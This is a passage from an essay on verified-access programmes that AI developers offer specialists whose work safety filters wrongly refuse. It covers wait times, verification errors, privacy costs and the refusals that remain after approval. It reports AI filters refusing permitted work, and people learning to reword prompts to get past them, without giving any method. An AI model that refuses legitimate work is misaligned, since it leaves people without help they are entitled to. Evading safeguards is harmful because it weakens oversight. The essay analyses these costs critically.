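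Anthropic took longer to provide approved access for biologists. In August 2026, *Expanding support for scientists* told researchers in biology and chemistry that they would have to keep using Anthropic's less capable Opus models while the company set up an access programme with the US government. Anthropic has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals safeguards that allow more biology. Until that programme began, the specialists with the strongest reason to get round the filter had no approved way to avoid it on Fable.

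Verification can be quick when someone has a public record. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. The newsletter infers that published work tied to a specific organisation helps an applicant. A check that fast is much better for a refused user than an afternoon of rewording prompts. But one case proves little about the usual wait, and Anthropic warns that reviews for Red Team Access are currently taking longer than its two-week target.

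Verification checks are sometimes wrong too. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, after what it called a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or describe the checks behind it. Someone who applied because a filter had wrongly refused them could then be wrongly refused again, with even less explanation.

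Applicants also give up privacy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that, depending on the method, the company can store a scan of an identity document, a photograph or video, and measurements of the user's face. Anthropic also requires most members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor misuse. Many security professionals will accept this as part of the job. Someone with a private question about their health probably won't, and the user in Tang and colleagues' study who already felt watched would have even more reason not to apply.

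Approval doesn't end false refusals either. Anthropic tells approved users to expect some blocks on permitted work, and each tier covers only certain tasks. Approval is also fairly imprecise, because on Anthropic's Team plans it applies to everyone in the organisation, including colleagues who do no security work.

These programmes should still reduce learned evasion more than any change of wording could, because they spare specialists the refusals that would lead them to practise it. They do nothing for novelists, students or curious people without credentials. Those users still depend on the ordinary filter, and once professionals stop using it, the developer will hear fewer expert complaints about its mistakes. A developer that opens a verified route should therefore keep measuring false refusals among the people who can't use it.
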